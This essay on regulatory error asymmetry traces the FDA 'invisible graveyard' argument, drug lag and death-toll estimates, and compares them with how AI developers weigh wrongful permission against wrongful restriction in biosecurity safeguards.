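# Regulatory error asymmetry and the "invisible graveyard" as a precedent for AI safeguards

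## What are the two errors, and what is the invisible graveyard?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States. It can err by approving a drug that hurts people, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped them. Since the 1970s, critics of the agency, mostly economists and writers at free-market think tanks, have argued that it leans too far towards delay. They argue that reporters can find the victims of a bad drug, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a good one was delayed or rejected. The critics call these unidentified deaths the "invisible graveyard".

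Companies that build large AI models now face a similar decision. A model that helps one biologist design a vaccine might help someone else make a weapon, so developers train their models to refuse certain questions and add filters around them. Some of those refusals block the vaccine researcher. How far the FDA's record applies to this problem depends on the details of both systems, and on some statistical terms that have opposite meanings in the two fields.

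### How a drug gets approved

Under what economists call approval regulation, nobody in the United States may sell a new drug until a government body has judged the required tests. A company starts with laboratory and animal studies, and only about one candidate in a thousand reaches human trials. The company must apply for permission to run those trials through an Investigational New Drug application. The trials run in three phases. Phase I gives the drug to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase II tries it on patients who have the disease and looks for early signs of benefit. Phase III is large and expensive, and normally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a randomised trial.

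Almost nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail during them, and in one study half of those that got to Phase III never reached the market. If a drug succeeds in trials, the company files a New Drug Application, and FDA staff decide whether the drug is "safe and effective". Getting from the first promising signs to approval can take 10 to 15 years, and one analysis put the cost above $1.3 billion as of 2014. Approval covers a particular use, but doctors may then prescribe the drug for other conditions ("off-label").

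The 1906 federal drug law required little more than that a medicine have the qualities its maker claimed, and Congress added a safety requirement in 1938. Thalidomide, a European remedy for morning sickness, later caused severe deformities in newborns. Frances Oldham Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it in 1960, and it never reached the US market. *The Invisible Graveyard*, a newsletter essay by Pandolfi that is hostile to what followed, recounts that Congress responded to the scandal overseas by unanimously passing the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962. The amendment required proof that a drug was effective, in addition to proof that it was safe. This response was somewhat odd, because thalidomide was a safety disaster and the FDA had kept it off sale under the old law.

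Drug development and approval took longer after the 1962 amendment. Alex Tabarrok, an economist and persistent critic of the FDA, reports in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* that before 1962 the average drug took seven months from application to approval. After the amendment, the FDA could prescribe how companies ran their trials, which Tabarrok says added years to development. By the early 1980s, the FDA took more than two and a half years on average to review a New Drug Application, according to Henry Miller, a physician who worked there at the time. Reviews have since become much faster, largely because a 1992 law lets the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In the mid-2010s, Tabarrok wrote on the blog Marginal Revolution that this law had made the FDA faster on average than its European counterpart.

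"Drug lag" is the delay between a drug reaching patients in one country and reaching them in another. The term was in use by the late 1970s, when the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* blamed the efficacy requirement for keeping drugs sold abroad out of American pharmacies, and described patients travelling overseas to get them. Drug lag also affected the response to an outbreak of type B meningitis at Princeton University in 2013. A vaccine was available in Europe and Australia, but the FDA had not approved it, and Princeton could offer it to students only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had lobbied for special permission to import it.

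Drug lag compares one country's delay with another's, so it can be zero even when the delay is long. Econlib, an economics website, makes this point against people reassured by international comparisons. If every country tests for a decade, no country lags, but patients everywhere wait. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* argues that more testing also makes drugs more expensive to develop, so companies never develop some of the drugs they otherwise would have. This is called "drug loss". Researchers can measure lag because the delayed drug exists somewhere, but they have to infer drug loss.

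### The four cells

Daniel Klein and Tabarrok lay out the possible outcomes of an approval decision in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*. Simplified, their table looks like this:

| | The drug is beneficial | The drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The FDA allows it** | Correct decision | Type I error |
| **The FDA does not allow it** | Type II error | Correct decision |

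The terms "type I error" and "type II error" come from statistics. A clinical trial starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing (the "null hypothesis") and tests whether the data are surprising enough to reject it. A type I error is a false alarm, where the trial seems to show an effect but the drug does not work. A type II error is a miss, where the drug works but the trial fails to show it. Drug trials usually limit the chance of a false alarm to 2.5%.

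Writers on drug policy use the terms more loosely than that. In the statistical sense, a type I error lets through a drug that does not work, whereas Klein and Tabarrok's type I cell holds a drug that does harm. A useless drug can do harm, for instance by taking the place of a treatment that works, but a useless drug and a poisonous one are not equally bad. The critics use "type II error" even more loosely. They apply it to a good drug that arrives three years late, even if the drug passed every trial at the first attempt and no statistical test went wrong. They often also include drugs that nobody developed, which never had a trial.

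Some drugs don't fit in one column of the two-by-two table. Tabarrok imagines a drug that helps half of the people who take it and causes serious liver damage in the other half. He would approve it and work out which patients belong in which half. The table doesn't include that option because it classifies each drug as beneficial or not, when that depends on the patient.

Even in the drug debate, writers number the two errors differently. *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (Williams 2018), a newspaper column by the George Mason economist Walter E. Williams, defines a type I error as rejecting or delaying a good drug and a type II error as approving a dangerous one, the reverse of Klein and Tabarrok. Williams's numbering makes sense if the starting assumption is that the drug is safe and effective, and the test is whether the evidence overturns that. Statisticians testing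 drugs do not start from that assumption, though, and most of the literature follows Klein and Tabarrok.

### Where the phrase comes from

The idea is much older than the phrase, and none of the passages cited here mentions a graveyard. In *Deadly Overcaution*, Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked how many people had died the day before the FDA announced a life-saving approval. In *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, he called the victims of mistaken approvals "highly visible" and the victims of delay "practically invisible". Williams made the same point in an October 2014 column, summing up the agency's attitude as "no problem as long as the victims are invisible".

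The earliest use of "invisible graveyard" that a search turns up is in Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post of 26 August 2015, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* When the FDA fails to approve a good drug, he wrote, "people die but the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." An earlier use may well exist in print or in a talk. The Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian publisher, reprinted the post the next day as *A Deadly Caution* (2015). By December, the blogger Jim Rose had used the phrase in New Zealand, in *How big is Medsafe's invisible graveyard?* (2015), to criticize that country's drug regulator for repeating reviews that other countries had already done. When Donald Trump was choosing an FDA commissioner after his first election, Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution that drug lag and drug loss "fill invisible graveyards".

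Williams's column of December 2018 carried the phrase to a wider audience. He defined it as a term for people who would have lived but died because a cure was "bottled up" in the regulatory process, and he did not claim to have invented it. Other outlets ran the column, *The Patriot Post* among them, and within two weeks a finance blog, Mind and Market (2018), was crediting the phrase to "Prof Williams". (The same blogger quietly put the type I and type II labels back in their usual order.)

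In early 2021 Tabarrok wrote in *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* that before Covid-19 only a few people, "mostly libertarians", had been able to see the graveyard. As evidence that this had changed, he cited a *New York Times* column in which Ezra Klein, a liberal journalist, attacked the FDA for being slow to approve home tests.

### How AI developers restrict hazardous knowledge

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text and then answers users' questions. Developers can intervene at several points in this process. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, catalogues most of the methods.

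The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which developers remove documents such as protocols for engineering pathogens before training begins. The Forum concedes that it is hard to remove everything dangerous without also losing useful biology, and that a dangerous ability can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking material. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training, for example by further training that overwrites it. It has proved fragile because a small amount of retraining can bring the knowledge back, and a model can sometimes reconstruct it from related facts.

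Refusal training, one of the most widely used methods, teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in place. Users can get around it with clever prompts, known as jailbreaks, and anyone able to retrain the model can get around it too.

Other safeguards sit outside the model. A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that scans requests and answers and flags any that appear dangerous. The simplest response to a flagged request is to block it. A milder response, called fallback, sends the request to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

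Finally, developers can vary the rules by user. In a trusted access programme, vetted users get looser safeguards than the public. The Forum lists related measures, such as identity checks and staged releases that begin with verified researchers. It also notes that checks put off legitimate users and exclude those with a good reason to stay anonymous, and that a determined impostor can use a stolen identity.

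Developers combine these methods. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said that it trained its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. For dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as questions about virology experiments), the models would give high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions. Always-on filters would block suspicious answers and trigger automated review, with human review when needed. Vetted institutions would eventually get more helpful versions. The company wrote that the default for everyone else would "intentionally err on the side of caution", a trade-off that FDA officials seldom state so frankly.

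The methods differ in how easy their mistakes are to notice. When a classifier blocks a harmless question, it leaves a record in a log and probably an annoyed user. Data filtering leaves no such evidence, so a researcher whose model is vague about viral proteins can't tell whether the developer removed the relevant papers or the model was never good at virology.

### Why "false positive" misleads

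The Forum warns that filters may produce many "false positives, blocking legitimate scientific queries". Readers who know the drug literature are likely to misunderstand this. In statistics a false positive is a type I error, which in the drug debate means letting a bad drug onto the market. That error comes from too little caution, whereas the Forum is describing filters that are too cautious.

The confusion arises because the two tests look for different things. A clinical trial looks for benefit, so a positive result opens the gate, and a false positive lets something bad through. A safety classifier looks for danger, so a positive result closes the gate, and a false positive shuts out something good. Matched by their effects, the terms line up as follows:

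| Drug approval | AI safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Type I error: the FDA approves a harmful drug | False negative: the classifier misses a dangerous request and the model answers it |
| Type II error: the FDA delays or rejects a beneficial drug | False positive: the classifier flags a harmless request and the system blocks it |

The remedy is to name each error for what happened instead of using the statistical terms. A *wrongful permission* is allowing something that does net harm, such as approving a bad drug or answering a dangerous request. A *wrongful restriction* is withholding something that would do net good, such as delaying a good drug or blocking a legitimate researcher. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, similarly describes a regulator's two mistakes as permitting something bad and preventing something good.

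"Wrongful" here describes the outcome and does not assign blame. The FDA can make the best possible decision on the evidence it has and still turn away a drug that would have saved people. The same is true of an AI developer, who often has less to go on. Tabarrok's imaginary drug, which cures half its patients and injures the rest, becomes a good drug once doctors have a test that tells the two groups apart. A dual-use question can come from people with good or bad purposes, and a classifier that reads only the question's text cannot tell them apart.

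## Why would a regulator rather delay a good drug than approve a bad one?

Critics argue that FDA officials suffer for approving a bad drug and almost never for keeping a good one off the market. Klein and Tabarrok illustrate this with an imaginary sick child. If a newly approved drug makes him gravely ill, reporters film him in hospital, and if he dies they interview his parents. The public blames the manufacturer and the officials who approved the drug. Nobody can sue those officials for negligence, but a congressional hearing or a television exposé can damage their careers.

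Now suppose the child dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured. His parents have probably never heard of the drug. If they ask about it, the FDA can reply that it must resolve the safety questions before releasing an unproven drug, and they can't effectively dispute that. The death looks like an ordinary death from the disease, so no reporter calls and no official has to explain it. This can affect even officials who care about such deaths, if they respond to the complaints they receive.

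Kazman, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute around 1990, argued that the FDA had come to see every new drug as a potential thalidomide. The agency's most famous hero, Frances Kelsey, received the President's Gold Medal for withholding that drug's approval. Kazman also thought that fear of another thalidomide raised the bar for new drugs when a disease already had a tolerable treatment. Few people notice when a better drug never arrives.

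In the early 1980s, Henry Miller headed the FDA team reviewing human insulin made by genetically engineered microbes. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, a small fraction of the usual time. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller, whom Klein and Tabarrok quote, says this was typical.

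The anecdote is good evidence of a motive, but it is one man's recollection, and the supervisor's worry delayed the insulin by a few weeks at most. The FDA approved it in October 1982, about five months after the application.

### What Congress investigated

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner from 1973 to 1976, blamed Congress for this preference. In all of the agency's history, he said, "I am unable to find a single instance where a Congressional committee investigated" a failure to approve a new drug. He added that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Critics of the FDA often quote the remark, usually second-hand, and writers usually date it to 1974. Kazman took it from a 1983 book by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon.

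In August 1974, Senator Edward Kennedy held two days of hearings on how the FDA approved drugs (U.S. Senate, *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74*, 1974). His subcommittee subpoenaed ten FDA employees and one former employee who had opposed the approval of various drugs. They testified that managers had then moved them out of their fields of expertise. Schmidt had to answer their allegations the next day.

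In a 1985 FDA oral history interview, Schmidt called the hearing a "planned ambush". He said he and his senior staff spent weeks responding to it when they could have been approving drugs. If so, the hearing slowed approvals directly, as well as warning officials to be careful.

The testimony also complicates the critics' account, because these reviewers said they had suffered for being cautious. If they were right, reviewers faced pressure from inside the agency to approve drugs as well as pressure from outside to refuse them. Schmidt saw the transfers differently. He recalled that the cardiovascular division had approved nothing "in year after year after year", and he attributed this to something other than caution. He thought that breaking up the division had restarted approvals.

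Congress also heard the case against delay at the same hearings. Kennedy opened with two complaints about the FDA, that its "go slow" policies deprived Americans of treatments and that it was dangerously lax. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association told the senators that a one-year delay in polio vaccines or blood-pressure drugs would probably have caused more deaths than all the accidental effects of experimental drugs in the United States over the previous century. Tabarrok named this argument the "invisible graveyard" four decades later.

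Patients waiting for a drug have an advocate in its manufacturer, which loses sales for every month of delay. Klein and Tabarrok reply that drug companies avoid annoying an agency that will judge their next product. That explains why a single company might keep quiet, but a trade association can complain on behalf of all its members. The bigger problem with relying on manufacturers to speak for patients is that they push hardest for profitable drugs, which aren't always the ones that would save the most lives.

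Later events mostly fit Schmidt's remark. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Open Season on FDA* reports that a House committee subpoenaed testimony from FDA criminal investigators about fraud in the testing of Ketek, an approved antibiotic. According to the same publication's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under the Microscope*, congressional investigators later examined the approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm and reported that FDA staff had helped its maker, Biogen, revise its clinical trials.

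The FDA does sometimes face pressure to approve drugs faster. A 2008 opinion piece in The Washington Times recalled that members of Congress used to complain about "indolent, overlong reviews" before they began attacking the agency for the opposite fault. At a Senate hearing in 2016, the mother of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, urged the FDA to approve a drug made by Sarepta (Brennan, 2016, *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues*).

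Schmidt also repeated an old saying among FDA staff that an agency criticised equally from both sides is probably about where it should be. Equal criticism is reassuring only if the people harmed on each side are equally able to complain, and the critics argue that they aren't.

### Do bad approvals correct themselves?

Klein and Tabarrok also claim that wrongful permissions tend to correct themselves, while wrongful restrictions do not. A bad drug produces injuries, then complaints, lawsuits and medical review, and eventually somebody withdraws it or doctors stop prescribing it. When a drug is stuck in review, nobody can trace a specific problem to the delay. They therefore suggest that wrongful restriction is the more pernicious error.

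Doctors can trace an injury to a drug more easily when the injury is unusual. Limb defects in newborns led them to thalidomide, and a rare paralysis, Guillain-Barré syndrome, led them to the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976. The harm is hard to trace when a drug slightly increases deaths from a common cause.

In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, to heart attack survivors, expecting the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared them with a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. Outside the trial, patients killed by the drugs appeared to have died of heart disease, so they were as hard to identify as people who die waiting for a cure, and it took a randomised trial to reveal the harm.

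Correction can also be slow. Kazman cites a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, which found that more than half of the drugs introduced between 1976 and 1985 had side effects discovered only after approval. He complained that the auditors were demanding omniscience and that more testing would mean more delay. He has a point, but the finding also means doctors often learn about a drug's harms by prescribing it.

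### A simple model of the bias

Suppose the FDA thinks that a drug is good with probability *p*. If it is good, approving it produces a benefit *B*. If it is bad, approving it produces a harm *H*. Approval does more good than harm on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

When the possible benefit and harm are equal, the FDA should approve any drug that is more likely to be good than bad.

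Now suppose that officials feel the full weight of the harm from a bad approval but only a fraction *v* of the benefit that patients lose when a good drug is held back. They will approve only if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *vB*).

| Fraction of lost benefit that officials count (*v*) | Probability required if *B* = *H* | Probability required if *B* = 5*H* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
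| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

An official with *v* = 0.1 would reject a drug with an 80% chance of being good, even if the benefit and the harm were the same size. On average, that decision forgoes a net benefit of 60% of *B*. The values of *v* are illustrative, but they show that the bias can be large even if no one is indifferent to patients.

The encainide case suggests adding a second fraction. If officials notice only a share *w* of the harm done by bad drugs, the bar becomes *wH* / (*wH* + *vB*), which depends on the ratio of *v* to *w*. When both kinds of victim are equally hard to see, the bar returns to the correct level, though officials then care too little about both. The critics therefore have to show that the victims of delay are *less* visible than the victims of approved drugs, not just that they are invisible. This is plausible for a drug that causes birth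 defects, and much less so for a drug that causes heart attacks.

FDA staff clearly do count some of the benefit. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that an agency lawyer told Seidman thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. The lawyer was nearly right. The FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. In the model, the regulator approves a drug with a large enough *B* even when *v* is small.

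### Why people prefer to let harm happen

Career worries may not fully explain the preference for delay. Many people judge a harm they cause more severely than an equal harm they allow, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested this in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants said how many vaccine deaths they could accept and still vaccinate their own child. Anyone trying to minimise the child's risk should accept up to 9 in 10,000, but most gave a much lower figure. The reluctant participants averaged about 5. The result was similar when participants acted as a policymaker deciding for many children.

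A parent who accepts at most 5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths is treating a flu death as half as bad as a vaccine death, which corresponds to a *v* of about 0.5 in the model. That is a substantial bias in someone with no career at stake. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that much of the effect came from how Ritov and Baron asked the question. Baron and Ritov defended the finding but accepted that people differ a lot in how strongly they show the bias.

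The evidence is weaker for the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more help to a named person than to a statistic. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to a named girl in Mali and $1.14 when they read statistics about hunger instead. A 2023 replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, with about 1,000 participants, found no such difference. The case against the FDA doesn't depend on this effect, because a reporter needs a name to write a story about a victim, whether or not the name would lead readers to give more.

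### Reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues instead that the agency's power depends on its reputation for competence among doctors, scientists, politicians, patients and companies. Approving a drug is hard to undo, because withdrawing it shows all of them that the agency made a mistake. Reviewers who want to protect the FDA's reputation therefore wait until they are more confident before approving a drug.

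Carpenter's version also predicts caution but makes it look less selfish. Doctors prescribe new drugs without reading a hundred thousand pages of trial data because they trust the FDA's approval. If the agency approved drugs faster and made more mistakes, doctors might trust it less, and good drugs might spread more slowly. Some of the caution that critics attribute to cowardice could be protecting this trust, which benefits patients.

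Delay can also damage a regulator's reputation. In a 2002 paper, Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were shorter when the disease had received more news coverage and when a wealthier organisation represented the patients. This suggests that officials respond to victims of delay who can make themselves heard. Severity could explain part of the pattern, since deadly diseases get more news coverage and their drugs are reviewed more urgently.

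### The value of waiting

Delaying a drug can make sense even for a regulator that counts every life equally, as long as it will learn something in the meantime and can't easily reverse an approval. Economists call the benefit of waiting in this situation option value.

Suppose a drug has a 60% chance of being good. Over ten years, it will save 1,000 lives if it is good or kill 1,000 people if it is bad, at a rate of 100 a year either way. A trial that finishes in a year will show which it is.

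- If the FDA approves the drug now and can never withdraw it, the average result is 200 lives saved (0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000).
- If it waits for the trial and approves only a good drug, the average is 540 (0.6 × 900).
- If it approves now and withdraws a bad drug when the trial reports, the average is 560 (0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 100).

The drug easily passes the test in the previous model, since 0.6 is above 0.50. But if approval is permanent, approving it immediately is much worse than waiting. If withdrawal is quick and certain, approving immediately is slightly better.

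The case for waiting therefore mostly disappears if bad approvals correct themselves quickly, but it remains strong if they do so slowly, as with encainide. Early approval can also prevent the trial from happening, because patients have less reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

One exchange at the 1974 hearings shows how hard it is to tell bias from good sense. Senator Gaylord Nelson asked Murray Weiner, a drug company executive, about oxprenolol, a heart drug on sale in Europe but not in the United States. The FDA had reasons to wait. A chemically similar drug, practolol, had been linked to cancer in animals, two expert committees had advised against releasing either drug until further tests were done, and American doctors could prescribe an alternative, propranolol.

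Weiner replied that the practolol result came from a peculiar strain of animal and that oxprenolol's own cancer studies were clean. To avoid a slight possibility of harm, he said, "we have guaranteed the absence of a useful effect" for a time. Nelson had described a regulator gathering information while patients used another drug, but Weiner thought it was ignoring what patients lost by waiting.

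In the mid-1970s, practolol's manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. The delay spared Americans a harmful drug, but the FDA had been worried about a different harm, so the withdrawal doesn't settle the argument.

### The companies' side

The FDA can make mistakes only about drugs that companies submit. Carpenter and Michael Ting modeled this in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). In their model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run tests whose results the regulator also sees, and it chooses when to stop testing and apply. The regulator then approves or rejects the product.

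The number of mistakes in this model depends on the companies as well as on how cautious the regulator is. A company that can test cheaply may continue until the evidence is overwhelming, while one that is running out of money may apply early or give up. If a regulator becomes stricter, some companies will test longer and others will abandon drugs that might have worked. A long delay or a high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence about the officials' motives, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that they are lenient, because companies may have stopped submitting risky drugs.

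Schmidt thought that companies had their own reasons to be slow. If the FDA disappeared, he said in 1985, company lawyers would decide when a drug was ready, and fear of lawsuits would make them at least as cautious as the agency. Patients whom a drug injures can sue its maker, and patients who never received it generally can't. The incentive to delay would then apply to anyone whom injured people can blame, including a private company. (AI developers are private companies, though they work under different laws and markets.)

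### When the people waiting can be seen

AIDS patients in the 1980s were a major exception to the critics' rule that the victims of delay are invisible. They knew they were dying, and they knew which drugs companies were testing. They had networks to organise through, and some smuggled unapproved drugs from abroad. In October 1988, activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. Kazman calls this the first time that the agency's victims had confronted it in person and in numbers.

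During the AIDS crisis, the FDA let some patients use promising drugs before approval, allowed individuals to import small amounts of unapproved medicine, and began to accept trial data from community clinics. Public outcry over HIV also helped bring about the wider FDA reforms of the 1990s, according to *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008). Kazman attributed the changes to gay political power and thought that less organised patients would have got far less. Klein and Tabarrok say that even the AIDS protests put only moderate pressure on officials, who could always say they were doing their job.

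The protests can't explain all of the speedup, however. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987 after a review of only 107 days, a year and a half before the big demonstration. AIDS was almost always fatal and had no other treatment, so a working drug offered a very large benefit. In the model, if *B* is ten times *H*, the required probability falls to 0.50 even for an official with *v* = 0.1. The approval might show officials responding to pressure, or just to the severity of the disease.

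The rule changes are better evidence that visibility matters. AIDS was no more deadly in 1989 than in 1986, but its patients had become much harder to ignore. The same seems to have happened with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In September 2016, after a campaign by patients' families, the FDA approved Sarepta's drug over the objections of some of its reviewers.

Some AIDS activists later asked for more caution. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from the protest movement ACT UP, urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug, because its members worried that patients would be left without good evidence on whether the drug kept them alive. They had been among the visible victims of delay, but still thought waiting for information could be worth it.

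Both campaigns were for drugs that already existed and that patients could name. Nobody can campaign for a drug that a company decided not to develop because testing would cost too much. Activism can speed up a drug that is close to approval, but it does much less to prevent drug loss.

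## How many deaths have been blamed on slow drug approval, and how were they counted?

Published estimates range from about 4,000 deaths over seven months for a single drug to 120,000 deaths a decade for all new drugs. Critics calculated these figures by multiplying the length of a delay by the number of lives a drug would save in a year, not by identifying people who had died. The totals differ mainly because they chose different values for those two numbers.

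### Counting drugs: Wardell

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, supplied much of the data. He compared the United States with Britain, which had similar medical standards and also developed many drugs. His 1979 magazine article *Rx* covered nine areas of medicine from January 1962 to March 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs were on sale only in Britain as were on sale only in the United States. Among the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis.

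The gap lasted into the 1980s. Kazman, in his article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites a study covering 1977 to 1987. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States, 114 were already on sale in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average. Of the 186 introduced in Britain, only 41 were already on sale in the United States.

These figures give a slightly different sleeping pill the same weight as a drug that prevents heart attacks. FDA officials argued that Americans had adequate substitutes for most of the drugs they lacked. Wardell replied that substitutes are rarely exact, and that a patient who fails on one drug may respond to a similar one. The comparison also reflects decisions by companies. Wardell found that American firms first tested 10% of their new compounds abroad up to 1969 and possibly as many as 45% by the late 1970s. He blamed regulation for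 this shift too, though a firm that starts its trials in Britain will often launch there first whatever the FDA does.

To estimate deaths from missing drugs, Wardell needed a drug with a measured effect on survival. He chose practolol, a beta-blocker, which slows the heart and reduces its workload. He estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if it were given to heart attack patients and "used optimally". Later writers often repeated the number without that condition.

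### Counting drugs that never appeared: Peltzman

Wardell's method can't detect drug loss. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how many drugs patients had lost to the 1962 law. He assumed that companies want more drugs to sell when the market is growing. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that related the number of new drugs to recent prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already introduced. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 without the law, but the actual average was about 16.

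Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, objected that the slowdown had begun some months before the law took effect and had also occurred in other countries. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman had a partial answer in Wardell's data. In 1960–61, companies introduced 1.13 new drugs in the United States for every one in Britain, and in 1966–71 the ratio was 0.52. American introductions therefore fell by a bit more than half relative to Britain's, compared with about two-thirds in Peltzman's model. The effect still looks large, though the model's equation rests on 15 years of data, so the second digit of its estimate is unreliable.

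He then asked whether the missing drugs would have been any good. He reasoned that if companies had been selling useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out and sales would have dropped. But new drugs from 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman concluded that the law had prevented little waste and had imposed a cost on patients equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

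This test works only if doctors can tell from experience which drugs are useless. That is reasonable for a painkiller but doubtful for a drug meant to prevent deaths years later, as encainide showed. One of Peltzman's own checks also conflicts with the test's result. He went through the American Medical Association's drug evaluations and classed a drug as unproven whenever there was doubt. Eight of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 were unproven by this standard, against two of the 94 from 1964–70. He considered the money wasted on them too small to change his conclusion.

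Peltzman's paper gives costs in dollars and contains no death toll. It also leaves out drug safety, which he treated in a separate book. Critics of the FDA still often cite it beside the death counts, as if it supported them directly.

### Lives lost against lives saved: Gieringer

Dale Gieringer, then a policy consultant at Stanford, wanted a comparison measured in lives. He looked at diseases for which new drugs had clearly helped, such as high blood pressure, stroke, pneumonia and polio, and asked medical experts how much of the fall in deaths since 1950 was due to the drugs. He estimated that by 1977, drugs introduced after 1950 were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people.

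Spread over 27 years, that is a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 deaths per 100,000 people each year. If every one of these drugs had arrived a year late, the death rate in any given year would have been higher by that amount. In a country of roughly 200 million people, that means 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade. Gieringer then scaled this to the FDA's reported approval times of 8 to 19 months. The low end of his range, 21,000 deaths a decade, combines the shortest delay with the lowest estimate of benefit, which leaves out tuberculosis. The high end, 120,000, combines the longest delay with the highest estimate.

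To estimate the benefit of the FDA's extra caution, he listed every drug accident since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people. He then asked how many more Americans would have been hurt if the United States had suffered accidents at the rate of other developed countries. He estimated that the caution prevented about 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

Gieringer acknowledged several weaknesses. Most of the drugs behind the falling death rates were approved before 1962, when approval was quick, so he was applying the delays of the 1980s to the benefits of older drugs. Slow uptake is a bigger problem. High blood pressure and stroke account for about three-quarters of the lives in his table, yet in the early 1960s, years after the first effective drugs went on sale, only 12% of people with high blood pressure had it under control. That figure passed 45% only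 after a national education campaign in the 1970s. Approving the drugs a year earlier would not necessarily have brought the campaign forward by a year.

He also measured the delays against instant approval. Reviewers need some time to read an application, so a count of deaths from overcaution should include only those caused by the avoidable part of the 8 to 19 months.

Gieringer also used different kinds of evidence for the two sides of the comparison. He estimated deaths from delay using national mortality statistics, which include victims nobody could identify, but for harm from bad drugs he relied on reported accidents, which include only victims whom doctors had already linked to a drug. His list would miss harm like encainide's, so he accounted for unidentified victims only on the delay side. Other choices understated the harm from delay. He left out drug loss and non-fatal illness,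 and he compared deaths from delay with casualties that he credited the FDA with preventing, most of which were injuries.

Thalidomide makes up much of the benefit, and critics dispute whether the FDA deserves the credit. Gieringer called the escape largely fortuitous, because 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reproduce the birth defects. A 2024 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that the FDA never rejected thalidomide. The drug was still under review when the news broke, and the article argues that the FDA would probably have approved it eventually. Both points may be right, but the delay still spared babies, so a count of the harm from delay should also include the harm it prevents by luck.

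Klein and Tabarrok write in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* that Gieringer put the loss from delay in the hundreds of thousands. That describes only the upper part of his range. His figures give about 50,000 to 280,000 deaths over the 23 years from the 1962 law to his paper.

### The beta-blocker calculation

Beta-blockers are the critics' favourite example, because doctors now agree that they saved lives after heart attacks and the FDA was slow to approve new ones. Published totals of the deaths blamed on this delay differ by a factor of about 30.

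| Count | Delay | Lives saved per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer, from publication of the timolol trial | 7 months | 6,500–10,000 | 4,000–5,800 |
| A common popular version | 3 years | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Gieringer, from the first evidence in 1974 | 7 years | 6,500–10,000 | 45,000–70,000 |
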